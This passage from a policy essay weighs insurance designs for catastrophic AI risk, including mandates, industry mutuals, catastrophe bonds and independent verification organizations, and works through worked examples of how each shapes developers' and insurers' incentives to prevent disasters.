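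*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes three layers of coverage: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the worst losses. The scheme would give developers a shared interest in preventing routine accidents, but it would leave taxpayers to cover catastrophes, which developers have the least incentive to prevent.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, through which investors could carry some of the extreme risk. Investors earn interest on the money they put up and lose some or all of that money if a defined disaster happens. They would have a lot at risk but couldn't test a model themselves, so they would have to rely on somebody else's evaluation.

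Insurers can also prepare for disasters they have not yet agreed to cover. For years the federal government has required them to estimate losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. It would cost little and might show an insurer that one faulty model could trigger claims on thousands of its policies. But the exercise alone would not give anyone a new reason to prevent the failure.

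### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout thinks that a badly designed mandate would achieve almost nothing, and contrasts two versions.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Losses covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
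| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers must cover the named catastrophes |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several general insurers to compete for clients, underprice policies to gather data, wait to see what claims arrive, and exclude catastrophes if they can. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own. A captive pays its parent's claims with its parent's money, so nobody outside the company gains a reason to check the developer.

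The narrow mandate would deliberately require more cover than the market offers. Trout's contacts suggested that a few insurers might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit a year. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If half the premium went on claims, the price would imply a full payout every 20 to 33 years on average, although it would also include a large margin for insurers' uncertainty about the risk.

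These figures help explain why Trout is more hopeful than Weil about catastrophes. A disaster that costs a few billion dollars and happens every few decades would cost the insurer tens of millions a year on average, enough to justify paying for serious research. A trillion-dollar disaster that happens once in 10,000 years would cost it an average of only $200,000 a year, even with a $2 billion policy. The narrow mandate therefore improves incentives to prevent the first kind of disaster but has little effect on incentives to prevent the second.

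Since ordinary insurers would not sell enough cover, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual. If they refused, it would make insurers join a compulsory pool, called a joint underwriting association. Either would probably have the market to itself, which Trout regards as an advantage. Suppose five developers each have a $2 billion policy with a 3 per cent yearly chance of a full claim. Expected claims are $300 million a year. Research that costs $20 million and cuts the risk by a tenth would save a single insurer of all five $30 million, but five separate insurers would save only $6 million each, so none would fund it alone. A mandate also stops clients from dropping their cover once the research has made them safer.

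One of the studies Trout cites on monopoly insurers is about housing insurance in Switzerland, where the monopolies were public bodies. The Swiss monopolies are a better guide to how a state insurer would behave than to how an insurer owned by competing AI companies would.

### Would a mutual serve the public or its owners?

AIUC now publicly supports the idea of a mutual. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes one that would enforce standards, review incidents and fund shared safety research. It argues that lawsuits are a poor substitute because most end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. AIUC could profit from such a mutual by supplying its tests.

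In a shorter essay, Trout argues that a mutual would be independent enough because no single policyholder would control its board. That protects the mutual from control by one developer, but not from an interest all its owners share.

Suppose a repair would delay one member's launch, costing it $1 billion, but would cut the chance of a catastrophe that year from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The catastrophe would cost the mutual $2 billion and society $200 billion, so on average the repair would save the mutual $20 million and society $2 billion. A mutual that faithfully served its members would let the launch go ahead without the repair, even if nobody had captured the mutual.

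Insisting on the repair becomes worthwhile for the members if a disaster would damage the whole industry. If public anger and new regulation would cost them $150 billion in lost business, the repair saves them another $1.5 billion on average. The nuclear operators were in this position after Three Mile Island. AI developers may be too, but a developer that expects to win the market by launching first might accept the risk.

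Nuclear operators were also easier to govern than AI developers would be, because there were dozens of plants and most utilities did not compete for the same customers. In a mutual of five AI developers, three could vote to excuse each other's shortcuts or to impose a costly standard on a newcomer. American antitrust law exempts much of the insurance business, but Trout notes that the exemption does not cover boycotts. The mutual therefore could not arbitrarily refuse a developer, though it could still charge a newcomer more.

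Vote-trading would be harder if the board had an independent majority, or if members' employees could advise on technical questions but not decide whether their own company or a rival passes. Neither rule would change the calculation in the launch example. Only a larger policy, shared liability or a regulator with the power to stop the launch would change it. The FRONTIER Act would provide that power by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also require IVOs to report such a risk within 72 hours.

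In a compulsory pool, insurers would risk their own money and developers would have no vote. Trout expects such a pool to charge higher premiums and invest somewhat less in prevention than a mutual would, partly because developers would be less willing to lend it their engineers. These drawbacks may be worth accepting if the alternative is a mutual owned by three or four developers.

### Keeping the evaluator separate

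Under the CSIS proposal, licensed independent verification organizations would check clients against auditable standards, and insurers would use the results to set prices and conditions. A public database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation, would help insurers estimate how often failures happen and what they cost.

Under this arrangement, every insurer can rely on the same careful evaluation. A developer would have to open its systems to only one team, which matters when the evaluators need access to secrets. Insurers could require the unredacted report before providing cover.

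CSIS's version, like the FRONTIER Act, would also still let developers choose their own IVO, so they could pick a lenient one. The Commerce Department could instead collect a fee from every large developer and assign the IVOs itself, roughly as Gujarat's regulator assigned pollution auditors. With only a few qualified IVOs, random assignment would have to allow for conflicts of interest and for the time a new team needs to understand a developer's systems. The bill would already let the department order a fresh assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, similar to Gujarat's re-checks.

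The weakness is that the IVO would not bear the losses its mistakes cause. An insurer that lost $500 million because of a careless report would normally try to sue the IVO, but the bill's immunity would probably prevent that after a catastrophe. The insurer could only refuse to trust that IVO again, which would have little effect if the government assigns IVOs. Accuracy bonuses like Gujarat's would not solve this, because nobody can re-measure the chance of a catastrophe to check the IVO's report.

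| Design | Who hires the evaluator | Who loses money after a wrong pass | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer and the public | Officials can recognise a lenient IVO |
| Weil's mandate | The insurer, or it uses its own staff | The insurer, up to the limit | Courts hold developers liable and insurers sell enough cover |
| Trout's mutual | The mutual | All its members | Members fear a shared disaster more than a delay |
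| Public assignment, with insurers as readers | A public body | The insurer, up to the limit | The public body resists pressure and enough evaluators exist |

### Safeguards for a combined firm

A lawmaker or large customer that accepts a firm that both evaluates and insures can still set conditions, such as a minimum retention, the share of each claim that the firm must bear itself. In the earlier model, this share had to reach 24 per cent, or 40 per cent in a price war, before insisting on a repair was worth the risk of losing the client. The rule would have to stop the firm from reinsuring its share and make it hold enough capital to pay, because otherwise the firm could avoid bearing the loss. A minimum retention might also make the firm keener to hide defects that it finds after selling the policy.

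Separate reporting lines can protect testers from pressure inside the firm. The head of testing could report to independent directors, who would also set the testers' pay without reference to sales. Testers could share their results with the underwriters, but should not be told how much the client's business is worth. These measures would have helped at NHBC, where concern about customers' reactions influenced technical decisions. They cannot protect testers if the board itself puts revenue first.

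Re-testing by an outside evaluator can catch lenient passes whatever their cause. Suppose a firm has certified 100 agents, ten of which have serious defects. If a second evaluator re-tests 20 at random and has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a serious defect in an agent that has one, it has a better than 70 per cent chance of catching at least one bad certificate. The insurers that bear the cost of claims, or a regulator, should choose and pay this evaluator, because one hired by the combined firm would have an incentive to please it. An insurer of frontier developers would have so few clients that it could have them all re-tested.

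A developer refused by one firm can apply to another without mentioning the refusal. A rule requiring applicants to disclose earlier refusals, and the reasons for them, would let the second firm check for the same fault. Publishing refusals would also inform customers, but it might make firms afraid to refuse anyone, in case they are sued. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous count of refusals would probably identify the company.

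Limiting the share of income that comes from any one client works well for a firm with many small clients. If no client supplies more than 5 per cent of its income, the firm can afford to lose one in a dispute over repairs. The specialist insurer that Trout recommends could not meet such a limit, because with five clients the average share is 20 per cent. It would need a different protection, such as a rule that a developer needs a regulator's consent to change insurers while a demand for repairs is outstanding.
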